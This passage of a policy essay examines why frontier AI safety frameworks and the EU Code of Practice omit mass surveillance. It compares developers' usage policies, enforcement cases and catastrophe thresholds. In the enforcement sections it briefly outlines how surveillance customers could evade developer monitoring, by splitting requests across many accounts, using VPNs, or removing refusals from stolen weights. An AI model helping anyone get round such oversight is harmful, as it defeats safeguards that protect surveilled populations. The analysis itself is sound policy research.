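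CDT objected that the drafters had interpreted the AI Act too narrowly. The Act mentions harm to privacy when it describes systemic risks, and states that these risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. The drafters would assess only what was new about the most advanced models, but CDT wanted them to consider how widely people would use those models, because a familiar harm becomes worse when thousands of products depend on the same model. CDT added that the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, described risks to privacy as systemic.

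CDT also argued that rights risks sometimes grow with capability, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. This is a good counterexample to the idea that only weapons and hacking risks grow with capability, but it doesn't show that newer models are much better at surveillance. When CDT discussed privacy in detail, it concentrated on personal data in training sets. Even the code's critics gave little attention to customers who use a model to watch other people.

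Industry pushed in the opposite direction. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. This objection was to the code as a whole, so it can't explain what happened to privacy in particular. The drafters also had many opinions to reconcile. They received 354 responses to a survey on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

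The final text drops the separate optional list and moves its contents into the examples that signatories draw upon. It keeps privacy and adds concentration of power, but the examples do not include the word "surveillance", which appeared in the equivalent passages of the first two drafts.

The chairs defended a narrow scope when the Commission published the final code. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, they called the link to the most advanced capabilities the core of the legal definition. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the chairs warned that hundreds of models might pass that mark within a few years. They wanted the Commission to state that the duties apply only to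 "risks that are specific to the frontier of capabilities". They wanted to avoid burdening too many companies, but such a strict rule would also make it easier to leave out surveillance.

### What other EU law covers

The drafters were right that other laws address surveillance. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, would require the agency and the companies that sold it the records to have a legal basis for handling them. It gives extra protection to information about health, religion and political opinions, all of which the agency wants to infer. If the agency is a police force investigating crimes, a separate EU directive sets similar but looser rules.

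These laws mainly regulate whoever decides how to use the data, in this case the agency. A developer that only supplies the model has some duties when it processes data for a customer, but it doesn't have to test before release whether a new model makes population-wide profiling easier. The two kinds of law therefore complement each other, just as a ban on making nerve gas doesn't remove the reason to test whether a chatbot can explain how to make it.

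The AI Act also bans some uses of AI outright, and four of the bans come close to the agency's project:

- Social scoring: nobody may use AI to score people on their behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. This could well apply once the agency acts on its ranking.
- Crime prediction: nobody may use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Criticising the government isn't a crime in an EU democracy, so the ban would apply only if the agency claimed to be predicting offences.
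- Biometric categorisation: nobody may use people's faces or other biometric data to infer their political opinions, religion or certain other traits. The agency infers the same things from location and browsing records, which the ban doesn't cover.
- Live facial recognition: police may not identify people remotely in public places in real time, with some exceptions. The agency works from stored records and doesn't need cameras.

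Like the privacy laws, these bans concern particular systems and uses. CDT noted that most of the AI Act's other protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems, and that a product built on a very advanced model may not count as high-risk. If it does, a public authority may have to assess its effects on fundamental rights. But the product's developer has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by providing technical information, and it may have no way to change the underlying model.

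CDT found the rules for online platforms even less useful here. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest technology companies, doesn't require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

The AI Act also makes a large exception for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a government body or a private contractor. If the agency is an intelligence service and uses its profiling system only for national security, neither the ban on social scoring nor the rules for high-risk systems apply. EU data protection law also excludes national security. The agency would still have to comply with its own country's law and the European Convention on Human Rights, but those vary in how quickly and effectively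 they would stop it.

The exception concerns AI systems with an exclusively security-related purpose. A developer that sells a general-purpose model to the public seems to keep its duties under the AI Act, even if one customer is an intelligence service. If so, assessing the model before release would be one of the few safeguards in EU law that could still affect the intelligence service. The drafters' argument that other laws deal with privacy better is therefore weakest for the state agencies most capable of mass surveillance. A developer might reply that national security remains the responsibility of each EU country, and that the code was never meant to have private companies judge what intelligence services do.

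### What signatories have to reveal

Nothing in the published frameworks indicates that developers have used the open search to assess surveillance. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers only the four specified risks, and the frameworks of Anthropic, Google and xAI don't describe such an assessment either.

If a framework doesn't mention surveillance, readers can't tell whether the company considered the subject carefully and rejected it or never thought of it, because companies can search for other risks without publishing the result. Before releasing a model, a signatory has to send the AI Office a report describing how it searched for other risks and which systemic risks it identified. The code doesn't expressly require the report to explain why the signatory rejected each of the other risks it considered. The public gets a summary only if this is necessary for assessing or reducing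 systemic risks, and the company can remove sensitive commercial information.

The AI Office can find out which, because signatories have to record the key decisions in their risk assessments and provide evidence of them on request. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission's enforcement powers, which began on 2 August 2026, include demanding information, getting access to models and ordering recalls. Following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the AI Act, so the AI Office could in principle reject a company's reasons for leaving surveillance out. It could also accept the chairs' view that only risks specific to the frontier should count, in which case a developer could defend the omission by showing that older models are nearly as useful for surveillance.

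## Surveillance in usage policies

Most large developers restrict surveillance in their usage policies, which predate frontier safety frameworks. In 2022, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs recommended that developers publish usage guidelines against material harm, according to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). Their examples of harm were spam, fraud and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). They didn't mention surveillance, but several companies now ban it by name.

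### What the policies ban

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed wording. It forbids customers to track a person's location, online activities, communications or associations without consent. The ban extends to "analysis of previously collected data", so it covers records an agency already holds. The policy also forbids customers to build or improve surveillance tools, to compile dossiers to harass or surveil people, or to score people's trustworthiness without their knowledge or consent.

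OpenAI treats surveillance mainly as a privacy issue. Its *Usage policies* (2026) ban attempts to aggregate, monitor or profile people's private or sensitive information without their authorization. They also ban social scoring and the inference of sensitive attributes.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has a single line on surveillance. Its list of things that customers may not generate or distribute includes content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent". The wording is slightly odd, since the customer does the tracking, but the intention is clear enough.

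In its code of conduct for business customers, Microsoft bans unlawful surveillance and, separately, ongoing surveillance or persistent tracking without valid consent. The second ban has no exception for lawful surveillance. Microsoft also forbids US state and local police to use its services for facial recognition.

xAI's Grok chatbot now comes from a company called SpaceXSI, according to SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service*. The acceptable use policy of SpaceXSI (2026) doesn't mention surveillance. It bans stalking, doxing (publishing someone's private details), espionage and violations of privacy, but its examples of privacy violations are mostly about sexualised or misleading images of real people. By contrast, the social network X has a section on surveillance in its rules for outside developers.

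Meta has separate policies for its downloadable Llama models, its own AI services, and apps for its AI glasses. Somantix Ledger's *Meta Terms of Service*, a newsletter item on changes to companies' terms, reports that Meta copied six of the EU AI Act's prohibitions into its worldwide policy for AI services. The six include bans on social scoring, predictive policing, and scraping faces from the internet for recognition databases.

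The other five companies differ in how recently they revised their wording and in the exceptions they allow:

| Company | Date of wording | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 November 2026 | Tracking that people have agreed to; anonymised analysis; content moderation; authorised security research; legal research by police and courts; journalism; tailored contracts for some governments |
| OpenAI | 20 November 2026 | Case-by-case exceptions for specific partners, including police and intelligence agencies |
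| Google | 17 December 2024 | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic uses; uses with substantial public benefits that outweigh the harm |
| Microsoft | 1 April 2025 | Governments subject to independent courts may lawfully infer sensitive information about people |
| SpaceXSI | 14 August 2026 | None for governments |

The date for Anthropic comes from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. A recent date doesn't necessarily mean the rules on surveillance changed. When Anthropic rewrote its law enforcement section in 2025, it said it was only clarifying its existing position.

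An earlier version of OpenAI's usage policy required customers to get approval for national security or intelligence work. The latest revision adds law enforcement to that rule.

### Exceptions for governments

Anthropic may sign a contract with a government customer that tailors usage restrictions to the customer's "public mission and legal authorities", if it judges that the contract and other safeguards adequately address the potential harms. Its usage policy doesn't bar such a contract from permitting surveillance.

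OpenAI sets a firmer limit. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI states that it will not support mass domestic surveillance, a term that covers four activities by a government within its own jurisdiction:

- unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis or monitoring
- inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people and using them to disadvantage those people
- retaliating against people for lawfully exercising their rights
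- fabricating or manipulating evidence.

If a parliament passed a law allowing an agency to monitor everyone under a few conditions, the agency could argue that its monitoring was neither "unauthorized" nor "unconstrained". The next two items would still protect critics of the government. But the definition doesn't cover a government that monitors another country's population, because OpenAI accepts that states need to collect foreign intelligence under appropriate limits.

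### How a usage rule differs from a capability threshold

A usage policy mainly sets duties for customers rather than for the developer, as a frontier safety framework does. If a customer breaks Anthropic's rules, Anthropic "may" warn the customer or limit or close the account, but it doesn't promise to.

| | Capability threshold | Usage rule |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A model reaches a described level of ability | A customer does something the policy forbids, and the developer notices |
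| Testing before release | Required for each tracked risk | Not required by the usage policy |
| Who decides | The developer, for each model | The developer's enforcement staff, for each account |
| What the developer publishes | The framework and often some test results | The policy and selected enforcement cases |
| Security against theft of the model | Stronger at some thresholds | Unaffected |
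| How the developer can change or waive it | By revising the framework | By revising the policy, or by contract with one customer |

Because of this difference in testing, nobody has to assess how good a new model is at surveillance before customers start using it. A developer may test whether the model refuses some surveillance requests, but its usage policy doesn't require such tests.

The difference in waivers is smaller in practice, since Anthropic exempts vetted users from its filters against weapons misuse. But the assessment that led Anthropic to build those filters still stands when it exempts a user, whereas a customer with an exception to a surveillance rule may face no other safeguard against surveillance.

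In an overview of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic lists several areas that it assesses besides those in its frameworks, including discrimination, child safety and election integrity. Surveillance isn't on that list either.

### The agency as a customer

Suppose the agency with records on 10 million people opens an ordinary account and starts uploading them. This would clearly break Anthropic's rules, because the agency is using location and browsing records to build profiles without consent. It would also break OpenAI's rules, even before anyone looked at the profiles, because the agency didn't ask for approval.

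The agency would have more room to argue under other companies' policies. It could tell Google that analysing old records isn't "monitoring", or Microsoft that writing each profile once isn't "ongoing surveillance". If its country had independent courts and a suitable law, it could use Microsoft's exception to infer people's religion or politics. But Microsoft also bans predictive profiling that leads to unfavourable treatment, with no exception for governments, and a list of likely critics would probably violate that ban. SpaceXSI would have to rely on its general ban on violating privacy, and the agency would reply that it bought the data legally.

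A developer could then close the account, but the agency would keep the profiles it had already made and could take the remaining records to another company.

The agency might instead ask for a special contract. OpenAI's principles should rule the project out, because the agency wants to infer political opinions and act against the people who hold them. But the agency would more likely describe the project as finding threats to public safety, and OpenAI would have to judge the request partly on that description.

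If the developer had set a capability threshold for surveillance, it would have tested the model against that threshold before the agency could open an account. If the model had reached the threshold, the developer might have limited bulk profiling, vetted customers who wanted to exceed those limits, and protected the model better against theft.

### Accounts that OpenAI has banned

Developers do enforce these rules. Google uses automated systems and human review to look for misuse, according to its help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. OpenAI has published several cases in which it banned people working on surveillance tools.

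In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and debug code for a social media monitoring tool that probably came from China, according to The Star's *OpenAI bans accounts appearing to work on a surveillance tool* (2025). The operators claimed to have used the tool to send Chinese security services real-time reports about protests in the West. eWeek's *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT "Seem to Originate from China"* reports that OpenAI called this case Peer Review.

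OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described more cases. One user wanted promotional materials and project plans for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. According to Neowin's *OpenAI caught Chinese accounts using ChatGPT for a social media surveillance project*, the probe would search X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for content about politics, ethnicity or religion, or content its operators considered extremist. Neowin also described a proposal for a system that would warn of travel by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. Of these cases, that proposal most resembles the agency's project, because it singles out part of a population without suspicion of any particular person.

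OpenAI said these users typically asked for help designing or promoting the tools, "but not to implement the monitoring". The bans may have made the tools slightly harder to build or sell, but there's no sign that the bans interrupted any surveillance. OpenAI called its evidence a limited snapshot.

OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign*, published on 1 June 2026, described another cluster of accounts that probably originated in China. Their users mainly produced comments and cartoons criticising US technology policy, but had also asked for help designing systems to monitor social media.

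All these cases involve users with apparent links to China, some of whom used VPNs, which hide a user's location. They show that OpenAI can find unauthorised users who explain their plans to a chatbot, though a more careful user could have left out the sales pitch. They don't show how OpenAI would treat an approved government customer, or how many people did similar work without being caught.

### What developers can't see or stop

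A developer can close a user's account but may not be able to stop the user's project. In October 2025, someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but according to CyberScoop, the user returned weeks later with prompts indicating that the operation had gone ahead. OpenAI described the case in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026).

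This was an influence operation, but it was part of a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that the effort involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models that the operators ran themselves. OpenAI found only one ChatGPT account behind it.

OpenAI had no control over the operators' own models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it works, so anyone can download it. A user who runs one privately sends no requests to the developer, which leaves the developer with nothing to monitor and no account to close. Meta attaches an acceptable use policy to its Llama models, but the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* asks people to report violations by email, and a surveillance agency is unlikely to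 report its own. A capability threshold wouldn't recall a model that people had already downloaded, or bind a rival developer, but it could make a company reconsider publishing the weights.

Theft has a similar effect, because someone who steals a model can run it without an account and can usually train away its tendency to refuse requests. A ban in a usage policy doesn't make the weights harder to steal.

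Even a paying customer can be hard to monitor if the work is classified. OpenAI acknowledges in its principles that it may have limited visibility in highly sensitive environments. It wants government officials with the right authority and access to be able to oversee risky uses, and where necessary it would add audit logs or filters that detect misuse. This may work well if the officials are independent of the agency they oversee, but it won't help much if they approved the surveillance themselves.

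In early 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work to the US Department of War, after Anthropic's talks with the department collapsed, partly over domestic surveillance (The Intercept, 2026). OpenAI listed a ban on mass domestic surveillance among its red lines. In a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it also criticised companies that relied mainly on usage policies to prevent misuse in national security work. So at least one developer doesn't think a usage policy is enough on its own, though OpenAI was defending its own deal when it made this argument.

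OpenAI later added wording to the agreement under which, consistent with applicable law, its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". EFF, a digital rights group, doubted that the reference to applicable law would restrain the government. The word "intentionally" could also weaken the restriction, because an agency might collect Americans' messages while targeting foreigners and then argue that it hadn't intended to surveil Americans.

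Customers can also reach a model through another company. According to TechRadar, OpenAI employees said the Pentagon had used the company's models through Microsoft while OpenAI's own policy still forbade military use. Microsoft's version of the service wasn't subject to that policy. OpenAI now requires services that give others direct access to its models to get its approval first, although this doesn't apply to every company that builds a product on them.

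Finally, surveillance can consist of many small requests that look harmless because office workers make the same ones every day. The accounts that OpenAI banned in June 2026 had also used ChatGPT to extract usernames, remove hyperlinks and format data for worksheets, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026).

The agency could ask a model to summarise one set of records at a time, with a number in place of the person's name, and do the ranking on its own computers. A developer might still notice that one account had sent millions of similar requests. If the agency spread the requests over many accounts, it would break Anthropic's rule against coordinating accounts to avoid detection, but Anthropic would have to discover that the accounts were linked before it could enforce the rule.

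### Why purpose and context matter

The best argument for leaving surveillance to usage policies is that a capability test can't show what a customer intends to do. A model that links an agency's records could also help a bank trace stolen money or help a journalist work through leaked files about corruption. Its score on a record-linking test would be the same in every case. Anthropic's exceptions for fraud detection and journalism depend on who is using the model and why, which the developer can only learn after release, if at all.

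OpenAI makes a related argument about military work. It doesn't want a rule that permits all defensive operations and forbids all offensive ones, because the same capability can serve either, depending on its "purpose, context, and intended effects". It plans to decide difficult cases individually and build up precedents. Because this argument concerns military operations, using it to explain why surveillance is missing from the company's framework would be an inference.

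Usage rules also cover more than frontier safety frameworks in some ways. They apply to old models as well as new ones, and to individual stalkers as well as governments. A developer can add a rule within weeks of discovering a new kind of abuse, without first working out how to measure it.

These reasons justify having usage rules, but they don't explain why a developer would have nothing else. Purpose matters for biology too, since a vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask some of the same questions. Anthropic bans biological weapons in its usage policy and also has a capability threshold for them. It lets legitimate researchers apply for adjusted safeguards through its Life Sciences Verification Program, and it has a similar programme for cybersecurity. A developer could treat surveillance the same way, using a test to decide when bulk profiling needs extra safeguards and a customer's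 purpose to decide who gets an exemption.

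## The argument that privacy harm is too small in scale

A developer could accept that purpose matters for biology as well as for surveillance and still reply that the two differ in scale. A pathogen can kill thousands of people, while a privacy violation usually frightens or embarrasses one. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Frontier safety frameworks are for catastrophes.
2. People count a catastrophe in deaths, serious injuries or money.
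3. Privacy harm falls on individuals and rarely kills anyone.
4. So surveillance doesn't belong in a framework.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI don't argue in their frameworks that the harm from surveillance is too small in scale to include. OpenAI made a similar argument about persuasion, which it dropped from its framework partly because the risk didn't meet its definition of severe harm. Outsiders have come closer to making the argument about privacy. The law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) contrasts the catastrophes that Senate Bill 53 covers with "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns". But Goodwin is describing a statute, which doesn't explain why any developer left privacy out of its framework.

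The claim that frameworks are for catastrophes is hard to dispute, since the developers define them that way. OpenAI deliberately set a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. The claims about how to count a catastrophe and what kind of harm surveillance does are much weaker.

### How the documents define a catastrophe

Most US developers have to follow the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It sets minimum figures, but it also excludes some harms regardless of size, including those from lawful activity by the federal government. If the agency with records on 10 million people is a US federal agency and its profiling is legal, the law doesn't treat the result as a catastrophic risk.

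Legislators adjusted the figures while writing the bill. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier version required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in "damage to rights in money or property". The final version lowers the first threshold to more than 50 people and refers to damage to, or loss of, property. The kinds of harm stayed much the same, and they may well remain so, because the yearly review that the California Legislature ordered covers the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer but not the definition of catastrophic risk.

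New York's law has changed more. The original RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, set the minimum for "critical harm" at 100 people or $1 billion. The 2026 text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces that article, and its statement of purpose repeats parts of California's almost word for word. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026) describes the new version as closer to California's approach and gives 1 January 2027 as the start of enforcement.

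| Document | People | Money | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Four further criteria for a tracked risk |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 dead | $1 billion in property damage or losses | A single incident |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No figure | No figure | The most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" |
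| California, Senate Bill 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | A single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evades control |
| New York, original RAISE Act | At least 100 dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | A weapon of the same four kinds, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in what would be a crime |

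The California law counts serious injuries as well as deaths. OpenAI mentions only deaths, but it gives its figures as examples of severe harm, so the difference may not matter. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and addresses statutory thresholds in separate compliance documents.

OpenAI's main framework sets its damage threshold at "hundreds of billions" of dollars. Even if that means only $200 billion, it is 200 times California's threshold of $1 billion. Anyone who calls privacy harm "too small" therefore needs to say which document's definition they are using.

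### The sum for 10 million people

Suppose the agency's project harms all 10 million people equally. The total harm would reach California's $1 billion if the harm to each person were worth $100, and $200 billion if it were worth $20,000. California's figure of 50 deaths would be one death per 200,000 people, and 2,000 deaths, the lowest number that could count as "thousands", would be one per 5,000.

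A hundred dollars seems low for having a government agency read through your movements and browsing. As a rough comparison, the US Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people claim $100 to $1,000 each, without proving a loss, from a company that wilfully breaks the rules on consumer files. For 10 million people, that is $1 billion to $10 billion. An Illinois law on biometric data allows $5,000 for a reckless or intentional violation, or $50 billion for the same number of people. At these rates, the agency's project would reach California's figure but fall well short of OpenAI's.

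But this sum is weak evidence, partly because nobody knows how to price a profile. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) gave some shoppers a $10 gift card that kept their purchases anonymous, gave others a $12 card that linked purchases to their names, and let them all swap. About half of those who began with the anonymous card kept it, but only about a tenth of those who began with the $12 card gave up $2 to become anonymous. Both groups had the same two options, so the price they put on privacy depended heavily on which card they started with. An estimate of the harm per person could therefore easily be several times too high or too low.

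Damages of this sort also don't measure damage to property, which California's definition of catastrophic risk requires, because legislatures set them partly to deter companies. The agency has only copied the records, so the people in them still own whatever they owned before, though a creative lawyer might argue that personal data is among the intangible property that California counts. OpenAI's "economic damage" is broader and could include lost wages. If the ranking cost 100,000 people a year's pay of $50,000 each, the loss would be $5 billion, a fortieth of $200 billion.

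The California law also has a rule about a single incident, but it doesn't define that phrase. The agency might take a year to write its profiles, which could count as one incident or 10 million. Either way, scale isn't why the law excludes surveillance. The agency's model does none of the things on the law's list, so its profiling would be excluded even if it caused a trillion dollars of damage.

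### Whether deaths and dollars are the right measure

Measuring harm in deaths and dollars is useful because it lets a developer compare a pathogen with a cyberattack and stops a framework from growing until it covers every harm that someone finds serious. A company that had to weigh loss of liberty against deaths would be making political judgments that few people would trust it to make.

Still, whether a harm counts as large depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. Suppose a government uses the agency's ranking to keep its critics out of public jobs, off the ballot and under constant threat of a tax audit. It kills nobody, and after ten years the country no longer has an opposition. Under OpenAI's definition, the harm would be whatever economic damage someone could trace to the ranking, so the end of a democracy might not be counted at all. It seems odd to explain that result by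 saying the harm was small.

Anthropic's definition avoids this problem because it describes a kind of event without giving a number. Surveillance could fit it in principle, though the word "global" is an obstacle. One agency that profiles 10 million people in one country probably doesn't destabilise global systems. It may make its own government more stable, and that stability is the harm. A surveillance system that secured a dictatorship in a very large country would fit the definition better.

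Developers have also treated a diffuse harm as severe. When Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation to its framework, it described the concern as harm "at severe scale", even though manipulation, like surveillance, may do a little harm to each of a great many people.

### Small harms to many people

US courts often dismiss privacy cases on the similar ground that the plaintiff can't show enough harm. In *Privacy Harms* (2022), the American law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove reply that each person may suffer only anxiety or inconvenience, but that such harms become significant for society when a vast number of people suffer them. They describe seven types of privacy harm: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, discrimination, relationship and autonomy. Autonomy harms include chilling effects, in which people avoid lawful speech or reading because someone may be watching.

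The 2021 US Supreme Court case TransUnion v. Ramirez involved something quite like the agency's ranking. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The court let 1,853 of them seek damages because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. It decided that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm, because the false labels had stayed in TransUnion's files. The woman the agency ranks highly because she lives beside a protest route would be in much the same position until an official acted on her ranking.

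Citron and Solove were writing about when people should be able to sue, which is not the purpose of a safety framework. Ten million cases of mild anxiety are a serious wrong, but I doubt many people would consider them comparable to a pandemic, so adding up individual harms gives critics only a limited argument. The better question for a framework is whether surveillance affects a population in ways that nobody would notice by looking at one person.

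Chilling effects are a candidate for a large-scale privacy harm, and Jonathon Penney tried to measure them in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016). In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, about the agency's mass collection of internet data. Penney chose 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, using keywords that the Department of Homeland Security looked for on social media. He compared the articles' monthly views before and after the revelations, from January 2012 to August 2014, using an interrupted time series. This method fits one trend to the months before an event and another to the months after it, and tests whether the level or the slope changes.

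Views dropped immediately by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the measure, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. The less sensitive articles that Penney used for comparison didn't show a similar drop.

The study has some weaknesses. Its view counts left out the mobile site while many readers were moving to phones, although this should have affected the comparison articles too. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent extra readers to articles about terrorism shortly before the revelations, which would make the later fall look bigger. The data don't identify readers or their countries. They also don't show what people lost by not reading the articles, since some may have found the same facts elsewhere.

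In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar pattern in Google searches. They followed 282 search terms in eleven countries, and people became less likely to use terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

These results count against the claim that privacy harm falls only on individuals. Most of the people who stopped reading or searching had presumably never attracted the National Security Agency's interest. But a fall in visits to Wikipedia is nowhere near a catastrophe, and showing that surveillance can contribute to one requires an example of more serious harm.

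### Surveillance and mass detention in Xinjiang

From 2017 the Chinese government detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim groups in Xinjiang, in north-western China. Police there used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and flagged people for investigation. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), a Human Rights Watch report, examined the mobile app that officials used with the system. Behaviour that the authorities treated as suspicious included using too much electricity and avoiding the front door.

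A leaked police bulletin, published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in the *China Cables* (2019), shows what being flagged could lead to. In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two thirds, to camps, and formally detained another 706 as criminal suspects. The Chinese government called the camps vocational training centres and dismissed the leaked documents as fabricated. In 2022 the UN human rights office found that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity and that allegations of torture were credible.

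It is unclear how much of this harm the surveillance caused. Regional leaders built the camps and decided to fill them, after hiring a great many police, and officials relied on informants and people's family ties as well as the platform. Governments have carried out mass detention with much simpler tools. In 1942 the US government began interning about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry with the help of census tables and paper lists.

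However, the US government selected people by ancestry, which is fairly easy to establish from old records. The authorities in Xinjiang wanted to select people by habits, contacts and beliefs, which required a lot of data on everyone. Without the platform they might have detained fewer people, or they might have detained whole villages, and there is no way to test which. It seems most likely that political power was the main cause and that surveillance made the detentions faster and determined who disappeared, but the evidence doesn't support putting a percentage on the contribution of either.

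The case shows that a state can turn a list of suspicious people into mass detention within days. It isn't evidence about frontier models, though. Human Rights Watch found that the system relied heavily on human labour, with officials going from house to house and entering personal details into the app.

### Whether surveillance meets OpenAI's criteria

Three of OpenAI's five criteria for a tracked risk bear on scale: the harm has to be plausible, severe, and either instantaneous or irremediable.

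In Xinjiang, records were used to make a list, and the list was used to send people to the camps. That is most of the causal pathway that "plausible" requires, but it doesn't show that a frontier model would make the list much faster or cheaper to produce, or much more accurate. OpenAI doesn't demand proof that the harm has already happened, and it accepts that some safeguards have to come before any harm does. I think surveillance meets the "plausible" requirement, though a sceptic could reasonably ask for more detail on what the model adds.

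Whether privacy harm counts as severe depends on the threat model. Profiling by itself doesn't kill or gravely injure thousands of people, but it could if it led to mass detention. If a government used profiling to detain a million people and one in 500 died or was gravely injured, that would be 2,000 people. OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't mention imprisonment, so on a literal reading the other 998,000 detainees would count only toward the economic damage.

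Surveillance is rarely instantaneous in OpenAI's sense, because people may not feel the harm until months after an agency has profiled them. Whether it is irremediable depends on the country, and it fits that criterion best where the harm is likely to be most severe. Where judges are independent and newspapers can publish, someone can expose the surveillance and a court can order the agency to delete the profiles. Where the government controls the courts, the people who ordered the surveillance also decide whether anyone gets a remedy, and they may use the surveillance to stay in power. Even if they lose power, detainees cannot get back the years they spent in detention.

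The best reply in defense of excluding these risks is that a model wouldn't remove the main obstacles to mass repression. With biological weapons, the main obstacle is often expertise, which a model might supply. A government that wants to detain a million people needs police, prisons and the willingness to use them, and no model supplies those. A government that has them can probably find its victims without a frontier model, and one that lacks them won't produce a catastrophe with a ranked list of targets. On this view, Xinjiang is a reason to worry about governments but offers little guidance on what an AI developer should test for.

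This reply is strong, but it assumes that finding the victims is easy. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees, and an even larger number of informants, to watch about 16 million people. A government that already has police and prisons might still be unable to afford surveillance on that scale. For such a government, the shortage of analysts is an obstacle that a model could remove. A developer could limit its threat model to that case and leave ordinary privacy violations to its usage policy.

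## The argument from dual use

Even a government that is short of analysts would be asking a model for ordinary office work. The agency with records on 10 million people needs something that can read a file, match it with other files and write a summary, and so do many other organisations that pay for a model. A defender of the current frameworks could argue as follows:

1. Surveillance draws on general skills, chiefly reading, linking and summarising records.
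2. Journalists, fraud investigators, hospitals and police officers with a warrant use the same skills for good purposes.
3. A capability threshold measures skill and can't detect purpose, so no threshold could single out surveillance without also restricting the useful work.
4. So surveillance doesn't belong in a framework built on capability thresholds.

This argument is a reconstruction, since the developers' frameworks don't discuss surveillance. OpenAI has made a similar point about hacking. According to TechRound, the company said, "Cyber capabilities are inherently dual-use, so risk isn't defined by the model alone," and added that risk also depends on the user and their level of access. But OpenAI was explaining why it verifies people who want its stronger cyber tools, and it still tracks cybersecurity. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it calls the areas it tracks "dual-use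 categories." The first two premises are therefore as true of biology and hacking as of surveillance, so the argument depends on the third.

### Dual-use skills that developers already track

OpenAI's tests for biological risk largely cover ordinary laboratory work. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the tests OpenAI ran on a model for life sciences research. Each of the 108 questions in one test introduces a serious error into a common published procedure and asks the model how to fix it. Another test uses 52 procedures that scientists with doctorates had carried out in their own labs. A vaccine researcher would want a model to do well on both, but someone making a weapon would run into many of the same practical problems, so OpenAI used these tests, among others, to decide that the model had reached the company's High level for biology.

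A threshold can therefore be based on a skill that is mostly useful. It doesn't have to separate good uses from bad ones, because the safeguards it triggers can differ between users. OpenAI notes in its Preparedness Framework that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". It trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and made careful selection of customers the main safeguard. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon.

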